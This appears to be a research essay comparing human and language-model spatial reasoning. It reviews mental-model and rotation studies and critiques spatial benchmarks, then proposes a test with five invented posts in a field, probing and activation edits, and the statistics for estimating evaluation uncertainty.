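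If a person and a language model both answer 70 percent of a set of spatial questions correctly, the model is about as useful as the person on questions of that kind, but either could be using a map, arithmetic or word associations. Giving the same wrong answers to the same questions would suggest that the same things make a question hard for both, although a model can also learn human mistakes from human writing. Evidence that people form spatial mental models would tell us much about the language model only if both went through corresponding internal steps.

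A model can resemble people in one of these ways but not another. The best models outscored people on the letter-imagery task, but people and models made very different mistakes on many items.

### Readers who can change perspective

Taylor and Tversky (1992), in *Spatial Mental Models Derived from Survey and Route Descriptions*, set a human standard for learning layouts from text. They wrote two descriptions of each of four imaginary places (a resort area, a small town, a zoo and a convention center), which had 11 to 15 landmarks each. The route description took the reader on a tour, with landmarks on "your left" or "your right". The survey description gave a view from above and used compass directions.

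Students could read each description up to four times but couldn't take notes or draw. Afterwards they judged statements about the place as true or false. Some statements came word for word from one of the two descriptions. Others required an inference and were phrased either from the tour's perspective or from above.

One inference about the town of Etna was that someone driving from the town hall to the gas station passes Maple Street on the right. According to the survey description, the town hall is on the east side of a road that runs north and south. The gas station is farther south on the same road, and Maple Street leads off to the west between them. The driver is heading south, so west is on the right and the statement is true. The survey description never uses "left" or "right", so matching words between the statement and the description doesn't help.

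In the first experiment, readers were faster and more accurate on statements they had seen word for word, but their performance on inferences didn't depend on which description they had read. If they had stored the survey text and converted it whenever a question mentioned left or right, those questions should have taken longer. Taylor and Tversky concluded that readers remember the gist of the text and also form a spatial mental model that doesn't keep the text's perspective.

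This conclusion depends on finding no difference, which can also happen when a test is too weak. But the same test did detect the advantage for word-for-word statements. Two replications gave the same result, with small exceptions. For example, in one replication, readers of the tour judged tour inferences faster, though not more accurately, than readers of the survey did.

The students' maps were good too. In the first experiment, they averaged 0.7 errors out of a possible 12.5 after a survey description and 1.3 after a route description. Another group studied real maps instead of texts and did about as well on the statements.

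When drawing, people still tended to add landmarks in the order in which their description had mentioned them. In the second experiment, Kendall's τ between the drawing order and the description's order was 0.58, compared with 0.18 for the description they hadn't read. Taylor and Tversky suggest that people may rebuild a place in the order in which they learned it. Likewise, if a language model narrates a scene in the order of the passage, that isn't evidence that it lacks a representation of the layout.

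Researchers can easily repeat part of this experiment with a model by giving it one kind of description and comparing its accuracy on both kinds of inference. Equal accuracy would show that the model can make both kinds of inference from either kind of description, but it might do so by converting the relevant sentences each time. People's response times are evidence against that explanation in their case. A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token whatever the question, so its response time depends mostly on how much it writes. Researchers could count the tokens it writes before answering, or measure the probability it gives the correct answer, but neither is clearly equivalent to human response time.

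The model also has an advantage over the students because the description stays in its prompt while it answers. A closer comparison would block the model's access to the description before the question arrives, as Magnan and Kozlowski did with their added workspace.

### The time it takes to turn an object

The classic human result on rotation comes from Shepard and Metzler's *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects* (1971). Eight adults each saw 1,600 pairs of drawings. Every drawing showed an object made of ten cubes, with three right-angled bends. Half the pairs showed the same object at different angles, and the other half showed mirror-image objects, so people couldn't answer by spotting a feature that only one object had.

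People were wrong only 3.2 percent of the time, so their accuracy says little about how they did the task. Their response times are much more informative. When the objects were the same, people took about one second if neither had been turned, and the time rose in a straight line to between four and six seconds at 180 degrees. The average speed was roughly 60 degrees per second, so if θ is the angle between the objects, the time in seconds is about

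t = 1 + θ/60

People took about two seconds to compare two objects whose orientations differed by 60 degrees, and about three seconds when they differed by 120 degrees. Turning an object in depth took no longer than turning the drawing on the page, although a turn in depth changes the drawing much more. People therefore don't seem to have been comparing flat shapes. All eight said they had imagined turning one object until it lined up with the other.

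According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shepard took the result as evidence for mental processes that are irreducibly analog and inherently spatial. Pylyshyn's objection to the island experiment applies here too, since people know that real objects take longer to turn through larger angles. A program that turned a list of coordinates one degree at a time would also take time that rises in a straight line with the angle, although it could make the whole turn in one step. The straight line suggests that the process passes through the angles in between, but it doesn't settle what format the process uses.

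Researchers could look for a similar line in a model by plotting the length of its written reasoning against the angle. Longer reasoning at larger angles would be weak evidence of anything like imagery, because a model that wrote "turn right" once for every 90 degrees would produce the same pattern. Probing the activations for an object's orientation partway through the reasoning would be more informative. At least one model clearly didn't work the way people say they themselves do. When Hayashi and Hirata gave GPT-5.2 a tool for rotating objects, it never deliberately lined two of them up.

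### The drop at viewpoint questions

*Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* presents MentalMap, a text-only benchmark released in May 2026. Its questions cover 100 simulated houses and are written in eight languages (English, Mandarin, Japanese, Korean, Spanish, Arabic, Thai and German). The researchers tested thirteen models on six levels of difficulty. The table shows three models' scores in English, in percent. The last level gives partial credit, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those of the other levels.

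| Level | What the model has to do | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Give single facts about objects | 89 | 81 | 76 |
| 1 | Relate objects to one reference object | 83 | 99 | 75 |
| 2 | Combine facts about several objects | 52 | 43 | 49 |
| 3 | Answer from another viewpoint | 26 | 29 | 19 |
| 4 | Update the scene after events | 57 | 71 | 41 |
| 5 | Write out part of the scene as a graph | 71 | 88 | 74 |

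The researchers call the fall at level 3 a universal cliff. They describe DeepSeek-V4-Flash as dropping from about 89 percent to about 23 percent, but their results table gives 26 percent. The 26 percent appears to be the average of the model's scores when prompted to answer directly (10 percent) and to reason step by step (43 percent).

Most models did much worse at level 3, but calling the drop "universal" overstates it. The researchers say that whenever a model scored above 40 percent at level 0, its level 3 (viewpoint) score in the same language was less than half as high. Their tables contain exceptions. Llama-3.1-8B scored 41 percent at level 0 and 29 percent at level 3 in Korean, and Gemma-2-9B scored 42 and 26 percent in German. The researchers did not test GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash on the first three levels, so the size of their drop is unknown.

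One of the five viewpoint tasks, a true-or-false judgment about a rotation, also looks faulty. SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model that could barely answer questions about single objects, scored 100 percent on this task in Arabic and Thai but close to zero in the other six languages. A model that weak could hardly get a perfect score unless the correct answer was nearly always the same. Qwen2.5-7B scored 90 percent in English but between 0 and 17 percent in every other language. These scores probably reflect a bias toward answering "true" or "false" more than any ability to work out rotations. The researchers acknowledge that models may guess on this task and report that without it, the viewpoint score was still below half the level 0 score in 69 of 72 combinations of model and language.

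Asking models to reason in writing had mixed effects on the viewpoint questions. In English it raised DeepSeek's score by 32 points, Qwen3.5-Flash's by 24 and Llama's by 14, but it lowered Gemini's by 15 and Qwen2.5-7B's by 16. The faulty task may explain much of Qwen2.5-7B's loss. Qwen2.5-7B scored 90 percent on that task when it answered directly, which added 18 points to its average across the five tasks, so the average would fall a lot if reasoning changed its usual answer.

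Reasoning also interfered with formatting. At level 5, which required answers in JSON, the share of Mistral-7B's answers that a program could read fell from 70 to 7 percent. The researchers sensibly attribute each gain or loss to the model and the prompt together, rather than treating it as a measure of the model's basic ability. They left models with built-in reasoning for later work, so we can infer little from the cliff about the strongest current models.

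### The people who scored zero

The same researchers gave some of the questions to people, to find out whether the difficulty comes from the models or from the use of text. The participants, at least three native speakers of each language, scored 0 percent on viewpoint questions in all eight languages and averaged 41 percent on questions about changes to a scene. The researchers conclude that the difficulty comes from text itself, probably because a verbal description overloads working memory.

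The design makes low scores likely. The researchers chose more of the harder questions, and participants couldn't write notes or draw. They could skip a question, but a skip counted as wrong. The paper doesn't report how many questions each person answered. It also gives no human scores for the first three levels, so readers can't tell whether people's scores, like the models', were high on simple facts and then dropped sharply.

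A score of exactly zero is suspicious because the viewpoint questions included the true-or-false rotation task. According to the paper, people skipped only questions that converted between viewpoints and questions about several events, so they apparently answered the rotation questions and had every answer marked wrong. If 24 people had each guessed at random on one rotation question, the chance of no correct answers would be about 1 in 17 million. It's much more likely that people understood the question differently from whoever wrote the answer key, or that the scoring program rejected correct answers.

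This also weakens the argument from the eight languages. The researchers may be right that identical scores rule out explanations based on any one language, but a faulty answer key would also produce zeros in all eight.

Taylor and Tversky's readers changed perspective with few errors, which is good evidence against a general limit on doing so from text. Like the participants in the MentalMap pilot, they had no notes, but they also had to remember the description, which the pilot participants apparently had on the screen with the question. The readers' task was easier in other ways, since they spent six to eight minutes on each text, the descriptions were carefully organised, and they only had to judge statements as true or false. The comparison suggests that changing perspective depends a lot on how clear the text is and how long people can study it.

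Some models can also do it from text alone. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, answered most of SpatialText's perspective questions correctly.

The researchers plan to test their explanation by letting people and models write notes, which they predict will raise the models' average viewpoint score from about 14 percent to between 35 and 50 percent. But step-by-step reasoning already lets a model write notes, and its effect has been inconsistent so far. DeepSeek scored 43 percent in English, which is in the predicted range, while Qwen2.5-7B did worse. If a shortage of working memory were the main problem for every model, step-by-step reasoning should have helped more consistently.

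The pilot therefore gives very little support to the claim that text itself limits performance. Even if people and models both scored near zero in a well-designed study, that would show only that they were equally accurate, because they could fail for different reasons. For example, people might forget part of the description, while a model might misread the question.

### Mistakes that follow a pattern

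Tversky (1992), in *Distortions in Cognitive Maps*, attributes people's systematic errors about places to how they organise what they know, such as by grouping places into regions or relating them to a landmark. For example, people often think Reno is east of San Diego, when it is actually west, because Nevada is mostly east of California. If a model's errors resemble people's, they should show the same distortions and not just be equally frequent.

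Familiar cities are a poor test of whether models' errors resemble people's, because the same error can have several causes. A model that wrongly puts Reno east of San Diego might organise its geography by state, as people do. It might instead associate Nevada with "east of California", or have learned the mistake from people who wrote it down. Testing the model on a made-up layout rules out a copied mistake and makes a word association much less likely.

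Wu and Deng (2025), in *Spatial Representation of Large Language Models in 2D Scene*, used made-up layouts on a seven-by-seven grid. A reference object, such as an apple, was always in the center at [4, 4], and a second object, such as a fish, was in one of the other 48 cells. Five models, including GPT-4, received both positions as coordinates. In one task they completed a sentence such as "the fish is ___ the apple", and in another they rated from 1 to 7 how well a given word fitted. The human results came from an experiment by Hayward and Tarr (1995).

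Most of the models put a vertical word like "above" first more often than a horizontal one like "left", and people also favour vertical words. To measure the resemblance, Wu and Deng made a table M of the model's results for each cell and a table H of people's results, and calculated

difference = ‖M − H‖ / max(‖M‖, ‖H‖)

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Identical tables give 0. A model that never put a horizontal word first would have a horizontal table full of zeros, and its difference would be 1. GPT-4's difference was 0.33 for vertical words but 0.79 for horizontal ones.

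Even GPT-4 matched people only in part. People usually start with the word for the axis the object lies closer to, so if a fish is three cells to the left and one cell up, they tend to say "left" first. GPT-4 put vertical words first in a much wider range of positions than people did. Its small difference from people on vertical words may partly reflect how often both use them.

Wu and Deng suggest that gravity makes vertical words common in human language, and that models learn from text to use them often. English phrases such as "top left" also put the vertical word first. Either way, models resemble people mainly in word choice. A model could pick up this habit without representing the grid, and it could work out which words apply by comparing two pairs of numbers.

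People and models differed more clearly in their ratings. People rate "above" highest when one object is directly over the other, and lower as the upper object moves to the side. None of the models showed this pattern. Wu and Deng conclude that models have difficulty visualizing a scene. But the models had exact coordinates, and by those coordinates every cell in the upper half of the grid is above the center. A model that rated all those cells equally would be using "above" differently from people, not necessarily making a spatial error.

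GPT-4 judged "right" much less accurately than "above", "below" and "left". Wu and Deng suggest that leftward relations may be more common in training text, but they didn't count them. Not all models favor "left", since models in Jin and colleagues' study of imagined gaze followed a false "rightward" far more often than a false "leftward".

The weaker models' results are also hard to interpret because only about 30 to 40 percent of the answers from Llama3-8B and GPT-3.5-Turbo followed the instructions for completing the sentence, compared with about 90 percent for GPT-4.

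### Squares, rings and hexagons

An older study compared people and models on layouts that the text revealed one step at a time. Yamada, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Spatial Understanding of Large Language Models*, described walks on which the model found an object at each new place. A short version might go like this:

> You find a lamp. You move up and find a drum. You move right and find a kite. You move down and find a shoe. You move left. What do you find?

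The walk goes around a square, so the answer is the lamp. Other walks followed a ring, a grid of triangles or a grid of hexagons. The models had to respond without explaining their answers. The table compares the March 2023 version of GPT-4 with 18 people on walks of eight steps. Each number is the percentage of correct answers, and guessing would score 12.5%.

| | Square grid | Ring | Triangles | Hexagons |
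|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90 | 78 | 58 | 41 |
| GPT-4 | 69 | 22 | 20 | 5 |

People did much better on every shape, but the order of difficulty was the same for people and models. Yamada and colleagues suggest that square grids are more familiar to people and more common in training text, and that triangles and hexagons are harder to describe. The shared order may therefore come from the questions. Almost any person or model will make more mistakes tracking six directions than four, whatever format they use.

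GPT-4's accuracy also fell as the walks got longer. In an analysis of 6,100 answers, each additional step cut the odds of a correct answer by about 29 percent, while the number of connections in the layout made no detectable difference. GPT-4 may have had trouble with the calculation rather than the size of the map, but errors could also accumulate in a map that it updated after every step.

When GPT-4 answered wrongly on square grids, it named an object one step from the correct place more often than chance would predict. However, it also tended to name objects that were close to the right one in the text. Objects mentioned one after another on a walk are usually next to each other in space, so the errors that look spatial could come from the order of the text.

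To separate the two kinds of distance, the researchers listed a complete three-by-three grid row by row before the walk began, so an object directly below another came three places later in the text. GPT-4's errors peaked at distances of three and six, which correspond to one and two rows. If it had treated the grid as one long list, its errors should have become steadily rarer with distance in the text. GPT-4 was clearly using the grid's two dimensions. It could have done so with a map, but a model that added up the moves as symbols and missed one "down" would also be wrong by exactly three places.

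GPT-4's errors showed no such spatial pattern on the other two grids. With hexagons, it often named the first object on the walk, which helps explain why it did worse than chance. With triangles, its errors were no closer to the right place than random guesses.

The comparison with people covers only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether people's errors on the square grid also peaked at the neighbouring cells. This would be worth checking, although a person who forgets one step would also end up in a neighbouring cell.

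People and GPT-4 may also have had trouble with different kinds of description. GPT-4 usually did better when the layout was revealed during the walk than when the whole map was given first. But Taylor and Tversky's readers took longer to study a tour than an overview (497 seconds against 365 in the first experiment) and drew slightly worse maps afterwards. This difference is only suggestive, because GPT-4 had to remember only the places on its walk, while the readers had to learn the whole environment.

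### Equal scores on floor plans

Models have improved greatly since then, and the best now equals people on at least one difficult spatial task. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, an AI agent draws a floor plan from about 20 photographs of the inside of an apartment. Scores run from 0 for random plans to 1 for perfect ones. GPT-5.5, which was among the top three models when the test came out in May 2026, scores 0.362. By late October, Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 0.586, the same as the human score. Gemini 4 Argon scored 0.544, Claude Opus 5.5 0.512 and GPT-6 Astra 0.497.

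The tie is approximate, because people did only 12 of the 50 apartments. The agents also kept a notepad from one apartment to the next, where they could record how apartments are usually laid out. Those notes could help an agent guess a doorway that the photographs don't show, much as general knowledge of rooms helped the models in *Seeking in Space* that never saw the pictures.

Half of the score depends on which rooms connect. This half is measured by dividing the number of connections that appear in both the drawn plan and the true one by the number that appear in either. If an apartment has six connections and a model draws four of them plus one that doesn't exist, it gets 4/7, or 0.57, on this part. Most of the rest of the score depends on the number of rooms and doors and how the doors are distributed.

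The scoring deliberately ignores rotation and reflection, so a mirror image of the correct plan scores as well as the plan itself. The test therefore mostly measures topological knowledge, like that in the Tube map, and barely tests knowledge of left and right. The mirrored questions in *Seeking in Space* are more relevant to changes of viewpoint, and the best models were nearly always consistent on those, again with pictures.

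Andon Labs could learn more from the 12 apartments that people also attempted by checking which connections both people and models got wrong. If Gemini 4 Carbon and people missed the same doorways, the photographs might not show them clearly. It would be more interesting if both reported the same door where none exists, but even that could be a guess, since bedrooms usually open onto halls.

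## How to build a test that separates layout from wording

Most of the experiments so far fit at least two explanations, often because something else changed along with the wording. A better test would describe one small scene in several ways and change one thing at a time. Nobody has run the design below, so the outcomes given for it are predictions.

### Five posts in a field

The first version of the scene states every relation with a direction word:

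> Five identical posts stand on a flat, open field in Denmark. Their names are Dosk, Felp, Mivet, Plim and Tugg. Felp is 10 metres due east of Dosk. Mivet is 10 metres due south of Felp. Plim is 10 metres due east of Mivet. Tugg is 10 metres due north of Plim.

With Dosk at (0, 0), and one unit for every 10 metres, the positions are:

Dosk (0, 0), Felp (1, 0), Mivet (1, −1), Plim (2, −1), Tugg (2, 0)

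The names are made up, like "Mivet", because a familiar word such as "bed" suggests a position against a wall. In *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed that familiar content can interfere with reasoning. They gave language models statements ranking familiar things, such as US states by population, and asked which of two ranked higher according to the statements. When the models answered directly, they did better with true rankings than with reversed ones in 81 of 110 combinations of model and topic. Even invented names may have faint associations, so each new scene should assign them to positions at random.

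The second version implies the same relations without any direction words:

> Five identical posts stand on a flat, open field in Denmark. Their names are Dosk, Felp, Mivet, Plim and Tugg. It is the spring equinox. At sunrise, Felp's shadow points straight at Dosk. At solar noon, Mivet's shadow points straight at Felp. At sunset, Mivet's shadow points straight at Plim. At solar noon, Plim's shadow points straight at Tugg. In each case the two posts are 10 metres apart.

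At the equinox the sun rises due east and sets due west, so shadows point west at sunrise and east at sunset. In Denmark they point north at solar noon. Word associations with the times of day are misleading. "Sunrise" goes with "east", for example, but the shadow points west. A model might also fail because it doesn't know how shadows work, so it should first answer a few questions about a single post and its shadow.

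The other two versions give the same facts as coordinates and as a list of connections. The coordinates are metres east and metres north of Dosk:

```
Dosk (0, 0)   Felp (10, 0)   Mivet (10, -10)   Plim (20, -10)   Tugg (20, 0)
```

The connection list gives each bearing in degrees clockwise from north:

```
Dosk to Felp: 90 degrees, 10 m      Felp to Mivet: 180 degrees, 10 m
Mivet to Plim: 90 degrees, 10 m     Plim to Tugg: 0 degrees, 10 m
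```

In their study of room descriptions, Zhang and colleagues define information equivalence as turning one fixed set of facts into several texts. It's also worth checking the reverse, with a short program that recovers the same five positions from each text. The texts need bearings and distances for this, because a list of connected posts wouldn't give direction. The open field also helps, because it has no walls or doors that the coordinates would omit.

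Two formats can give the same information but require different amounts of computation. The coordinates already combine the four steps, so a model may do better with them only because it has less addition to do. The connection list and the stated prose give the same four relations in the same order, so comparing those two is a much cleaner test of format.

### Three questions and a visitor's note

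Each version comes with one of three questions:

- **Linked pair:** Which way is Plim from Mivet? (East.)
- **Inferred pair:** Which way is Dosk from Mivet? (Northwest.)
- **New viewpoint:** You stand at Mivet and face Plim. Where is Dosk? (Behind you and to the left.)

The linked pair appears together in one sentence of the stated prose. No sentence links Dosk to Mivet, so the model has to work out that relation:

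Dosk − Mivet = (0, 0) − (1, −1) = (−1, 1)

That is one step west and one step north. For someone facing Plim, which is to the east, west is behind and north is on the left, so the correct answer is "behind and to the left". A model that worked out "northwest" but didn't adjust for the direction the person faces would answer "ahead and to the left", which makes this mistake easy to recognise.

The scene also includes a remark from a visitor, always about the two posts in the question. For the inferred pair and the new viewpoint, the three remarks are:

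- **True:** A visitor, who may be mistaken, says that Dosk is northwest of Mivet.
- **False:** A visitor, who may be mistaken, says that Dosk is southwest of Mivet.
- **No cue:** A visitor, who may be mistaken, says that Dosk is older than Mivet.

The remark about age gives no direction but keeps the length and the warning the same. The false remark uses "southwest" because a model that copies from the description would answer "southeast", so a wrong answer shows which words the model probably copied. The true and false remarks each come before the description in some prompts and after it in others, because models sometimes just follow the latest relevant statement.

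Four versions, five arrangements of the remark and three questions make 60 conditions for each scene.

### What each explanation predicts

The table shows what a model would answer if it used each method alone. Lexical echo here means repeating the direction words that connect the two posts, or any direction word in the prompt if none do. "Guess" means the method favours no answer.

| Condition | Lexical echo | Semantic association | Symbolic composition | Spatial representation |
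|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated prose, linked pair | East (correct) | Guess | Correct | Correct |
| Stated prose, inferred pair | Southeast (wrong) | Guess | Correct | Correct |
| Implied prose, linked pair | Guess | West (wrong) | Correct | Correct |
| Implied prose, inferred pair | Guess | Southeast (wrong) | Correct | Correct |
| Coordinates, linked or inferred pair | Northeast, from the key (wrong) | Guess | Correct | Correct |
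| Connection list, linked or inferred pair | North, from the key (wrong) | Guess | Correct | Correct |
| Any version, new viewpoint | Guess | Guess | Correct | Correct |
| True remark, linked or inferred pair | The visitor's direction (correct) | Same as without the remark | Correct | Correct |
| False remark, linked or inferred pair | The visitor's direction (wrong) | Same as without the remark | Correct | Correct |
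| True or false remark, new viewpoint | Guess | Guess | Correct | Correct |

The first seven rows are for prompts with no directional remark. None of the predictions depends on whether the remark comes before or after the description. If moving the remark changes a model's answers, that shows how the model handles competing statements, not how it represents the field.

Real models probably mix methods, so we should look at which wrong answers are most common as well as overall accuracy. If most errors on the implied inferred pair are "southeast", for example, the model is probably answering from the times of day. If the errors are spread evenly over the other directions, it may just have failed to track the layout.

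The last two columns are identical in every row. A model that combines relations correctly and a model that uses an internal layout give the same answers in all 60 conditions. Accuracy alone therefore can't distinguish them.

Psychologists have had similar trouble determining whether people reason with layouts or with rules. *Mental models and human reasoning* (Johnson-Laird, 2010) contrasts formal rules of inference with mental models of the possibilities that fit what a person knows. To test which of the two people use, researchers have compared descriptions that fit only one layout with descriptions that fit several. If people build layouts, the second kind should be harder because they have more than one layout to consider. But according to *Mental Model Theory versus the Inference Rule Approach in relational reasoning*, this comparison has not produced a conclusive case against rules.

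The difficulty of different comparisons may still suggest how they are made. Suppose you learn that A is taller than B, B is taller than C, and so on down to G. If you work through the statements one by one, comparing A with G is harder than comparing A with C because it takes more steps. If you have memorized the whole order, comparing A with G should be easier because they are farther apart.

Russin and colleagues found that the same 40 people became more accurate as the distance between items grew in an order they had learned, but less accurate as it grew in a new order shown on the screen. They tested 18 language models using real-world facts, such as countries' populations, as the familiar orders and the heights of made-up people as the new ones. Fifteen of the models showed both patterns. The models' errors suggest that they worked through the statements describing each new order, although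 they could in principle have assembled the order before answering. This favours symbolic composition for newly described relations.

In a simple ranking, however, items that are more statements apart are also farther apart in the order. The field separates the two, because Felp and Tugg are closer together than Dosk and Mivet (10 metres compared with 14) but more statements apart (three compared with two). If errors depend on the number of statements and not on the distance, that would be some evidence for symbolic composition. It wouldn't be conclusive, because a model that places each post relative to the previous one would also accumulate errors with each statement.

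### Moving one post inside the model

Telling the two explanations apart requires changing the model's activations, so this part of the test works only for models whose internals researchers can access. If a model stores a position for each object, researchers should be able to change one position without changing the others.

Researchers would first fit probes that read each post's position from the activations at the end of the description, using control tasks to check that the probes aren't just memorising. They would then take a new scene that the model answers questions about correctly and edit the activations until the probe places Mivet 10 metres north of Felp, at (1, 1), instead of 10 metres south. Finally, they would ask each question in a separate run with the same edit.

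A model that combines the stated relations each time it answers a question has no separate position for Mivet to edit. The closest equivalent would be to change the relation between Felp and Mivet from "south" to "north". This would also move Plim and Tugg, because the description places them relative to Mivet. The new positions would be Mivet (1, 1), Plim (2, 1) and Tugg (2, 2).

| Question | Before the edit | Only Mivet moves | The Felp–Mivet relation changes |
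|---|---|---|---|
| Which way is Mivet from Felp? | South | North | North |
| Which way is Dosk from Mivet? | Northwest | Southwest | Southwest |
| You stand at Felp and face Dosk. Where is Mivet? | Left | Right | Right |
| Which way is Plim from Mivet? | East | Southeast | East |
| Which way is Tugg from Mivet? | Northeast | Southeast | Northeast |
| Which is nearer to Plim, Mivet or Felp? | Mivet | Felp | Mivet |
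| Which way is Plim from Felp? | Southeast | Southeast | Northeast |
| Which way is Tugg from Felp? | East | East | Northeast |
| Which way is Felp from Dosk? | East | East | East |

Five of the nine questions separate the two explanations. If the answers match the "only Mivet moves" column, the model is using a stored position for Mivet to answer questions about direction, distance and viewpoint. That would count as a spatial representation even if the model had calculated the position by rules.

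Questions whose answers should stay the same are as important as those whose answers should change. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) describes edits to CodeLlama-13B's internal record of which objects are in which box. One kind of edit successfully added the intended object but often disturbed the objects already there. A test with questions only about the added object would have missed this.

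*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) is a simple precedent for checking dependent answers. The researchers showed a vision-language model a Canadian flag and changed the internal state related to the country from Canada to Australia. This could also change the model's answer about the country's capital. The field test would check many more answers and predict which ones should stay the same.

The edit has to happen in the description, before the question, so that one change can affect every answer. Song and colleagues made their position swap in the question, but they also replaced the activations for the objects' names in the description with those from a scene in which the two objects were swapped. In the three text-only models, this switched 10 to 20 percent of answers on average across all layers. Changes to the description can therefore change the answer, although they often don't.

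A failed edit is harder to interpret than a successful one. The original description is still in the prompt, so the model might reread it and restore Mivet's old position. A model may also build and use its layout over several layers. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) points out that controlling the layout may then require edits at more than one layer. Researchers should try editing several layers before concluding that the model stores no position.

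Three further checks would make a success more convincing. An edit of the same size in a random direction should have little effect, and an edit to Tugg's position should not change the answers about Mivet and Dosk. An edit derived from prose that states the layout should also work when the prompt gives coordinates. If it doesn't, the model may represent the layout separately for each format.

If the nine answers depend on one shared position, they should also succeed or fail together. If each instead had an independent 90 percent chance of matching the prediction, all nine would match in only about 39 percent of scenes (0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39). A shared position should make complete matches much more common.

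Russin and colleagues used two interventions that researchers could adapt to spatial tasks. First, they erased the direction in Qwen3-32B that encoded the familiar ranking of US states by population. This lowered accuracy when the model answered directly from memory, but not when it reasoned through statements in the prompt. They then turned to attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from earlier words to later ones. Disabling 32 heads that carried information from the relevant statements had roughly the opposite effect.

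Researchers could block the model's attention to the description from the question onward, leaving only the activations at the end of the description available. The model should still answer well if it has already built a layout by that point, but fail if it combines the sentences only when a question requires it.

### Fresh scenes, fair options and human readers

A program should generate new scenes for every study, because published ones may be in models' training data. In An and colleagues' method, the program places the first object at the origin, then adds the others one at a time, each in a random direction from an earlier object. It then writes a question about the first and last objects, which it never links directly, and shuffles the answer options.

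An and colleagues measure difficulty by the number of objects added, but this can overstate the number of steps a question needs. The last object may connect to the first through only one other. If the program is equally likely to attach each new object to any allowed earlier one, a "ten-step" item needs only about three steps on average. An and colleagues found that accuracy rose and fell irregularly as items got longer, and suggest that models switch between ways of processing them. The uneven number of necessary steps might explain this pattern instead. In a new test, the program should count the steps between the two objects in the question and reject scenes that put two objects in the same place.

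For the linked and inferred pairs, the options would be the eight compass directions and "cannot tell", shuffled each time. For the viewpoint question, they would be eight directions relative to the body and "cannot tell". With nine options, guessing would score 11 percent on every question. "Cannot tell" should sometimes be correct. For example, without the sentence about Mivet and Felp, nothing connects Dosk to Mivet. Researchers should report these items separately so that a model can't raise its main score by choosing "cannot tell" often.

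A single response format can create an apparent bias or hide a real one, so the model should also place all five posts on a grid in some runs and judge statements such as "Dosk is northwest of Mivet" as true or false in others. The tester should also shuffle the list of posts in the grid task, as Jin and colleagues did in their follow-up.

Each model should answer both directly and after written reasoning. Written reasoning lets the model do the symbolic composition in text, and it can also hide the influence of associations. In Russin and colleagues' tests with reversed rankings, accuracy rose with more reasoning in 98 of 110 combinations of model and topic.

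People should get the same texts, questions and options as the model, with the description in view throughout. One group could work without notes, like a model that answers directly, and another could use pencil and paper, like a model that reasons in writing. Anyone who can sketch the five posts should get nearly every question right, so a low score in the second group would probably mean that the wording is unclear or the answer key is wrong.

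### How many independent results there are

Suppose that five models answer one kind of question about eight scenes, 20 times each. That makes 5 × 8 × 20 = 800 responses. If 80 percent are correct and every response is independent, the standard error is:

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 800) ≈ 0.014

The 95 percent confidence interval is then about 77 to 83 percent. But a model often gives the same answer every time. If the 20 repeats always agreed, there would really be only 40 results, one for each combination of model and scene:

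√(0.8 × 0.2 / 40) ≈ 0.063

The interval is now about 68 to 92 percent. Most real cases are somewhere in between. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, uses a formula from the survey statistician Kish to describe the loss of information. For m repeats with correlation ρ, the variance of the average grows by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The standard error grows by the square root of this.

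| Correlation between repeats (ρ) | Design effect | Equivalent independent responses | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 800 | 0.014 |
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 76 | 0.046 |
| 0.9 | 18.1 | 44 | 0.060 |
| 1 | 20 | 40 | 0.063 |

Jin and colleagues' repeats were so consistent that the last two rows are probably the most realistic. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows that related questions cause the same problem. Accounting for this tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. Questions about the same field therefore belong together in the analysis.

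Even 40 may overstate the number of independent results, because all five models see the same eight scenes. If a scene is confusing, all five may get it wrong. At worst, there are only eight independent results, and the standard error is 0.14.

To deal with this, Jin and colleagues resampled scenes and models separately 4,000 times, recalculating the average each time. The Python library *evalci* (2026) can resample whole groups of related answers. But no method can make up for having very few groups. According to *GYROval*, the usual correction needs about 50 groups, and with 11 to 20 models, tests designed for a 5 percent false-alarm rate have a rate of 8 to 12 percent. When there are few data points, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Bayesian models that include the grouping.

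### A worked example of a cue gain

It is useful to compare how much the visitor's true remark helps when the model can copy its wording and when it can't. On the inferred pair, "northwest" is both in the remark and among the options, but on the viewpoint question the model has to convert "northwest" to "behind you and to the left". The figures in this table are invented.

| Question | No cue | True remark | Gain |
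|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred pair | 68% | 88% | 20 points |
| New viewpoint | 52% | 58% | 6 points |

The difference-in-differences is the first gain minus the second:

(88 − 68) − (58 − 52) = 14 points

The remark helps 14 points more when the model can copy its wording. That suggests copying, but part of the difference could come from errors in making the turn. If the model makes the turn correctly 70 percent of the time, a 20-point gain in knowing where Dosk is would become a gain of only about 14 points on the viewpoint question. Errors in the turn would then account for about 6 points of the difference, leaving 8 unexplained.

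Researchers should estimate the uncertainty by calculating the difference-in-differences separately for each model and scene and measuring how much the 40 results vary. This also removes differences in difficulty that affect all four conditions equally. With an invented standard deviation of 40 points, the standard error is 40 / √40, or 6.3 points, and the 95 percent interval is about 2 to 26 points. Treating all 3,200 responses as independent would give a standard error of only 3.2 points.

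If the models tend to agree about each scene, it is safer to average over the models first and use the eight scene averages. With an invented standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error is 30 / √8, or 10.6 points. The interval, which has to be wider with so few results, is about −11 to 39 points. The same 14-point difference is no longer good evidence of copying.

The best remedy is to use more scenes and fewer repeats. Miller gives an example where a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Asking each question four times instead of once halves the variance, but no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds. Under the same assumption, one model's standard error is about 0.107 with eight scenes and 20 repeats, and 0.056 with 40 scenes and four repeats. Each design needs 160 responses per model per condition, or 48,000 in total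 for five models and 60 conditions.

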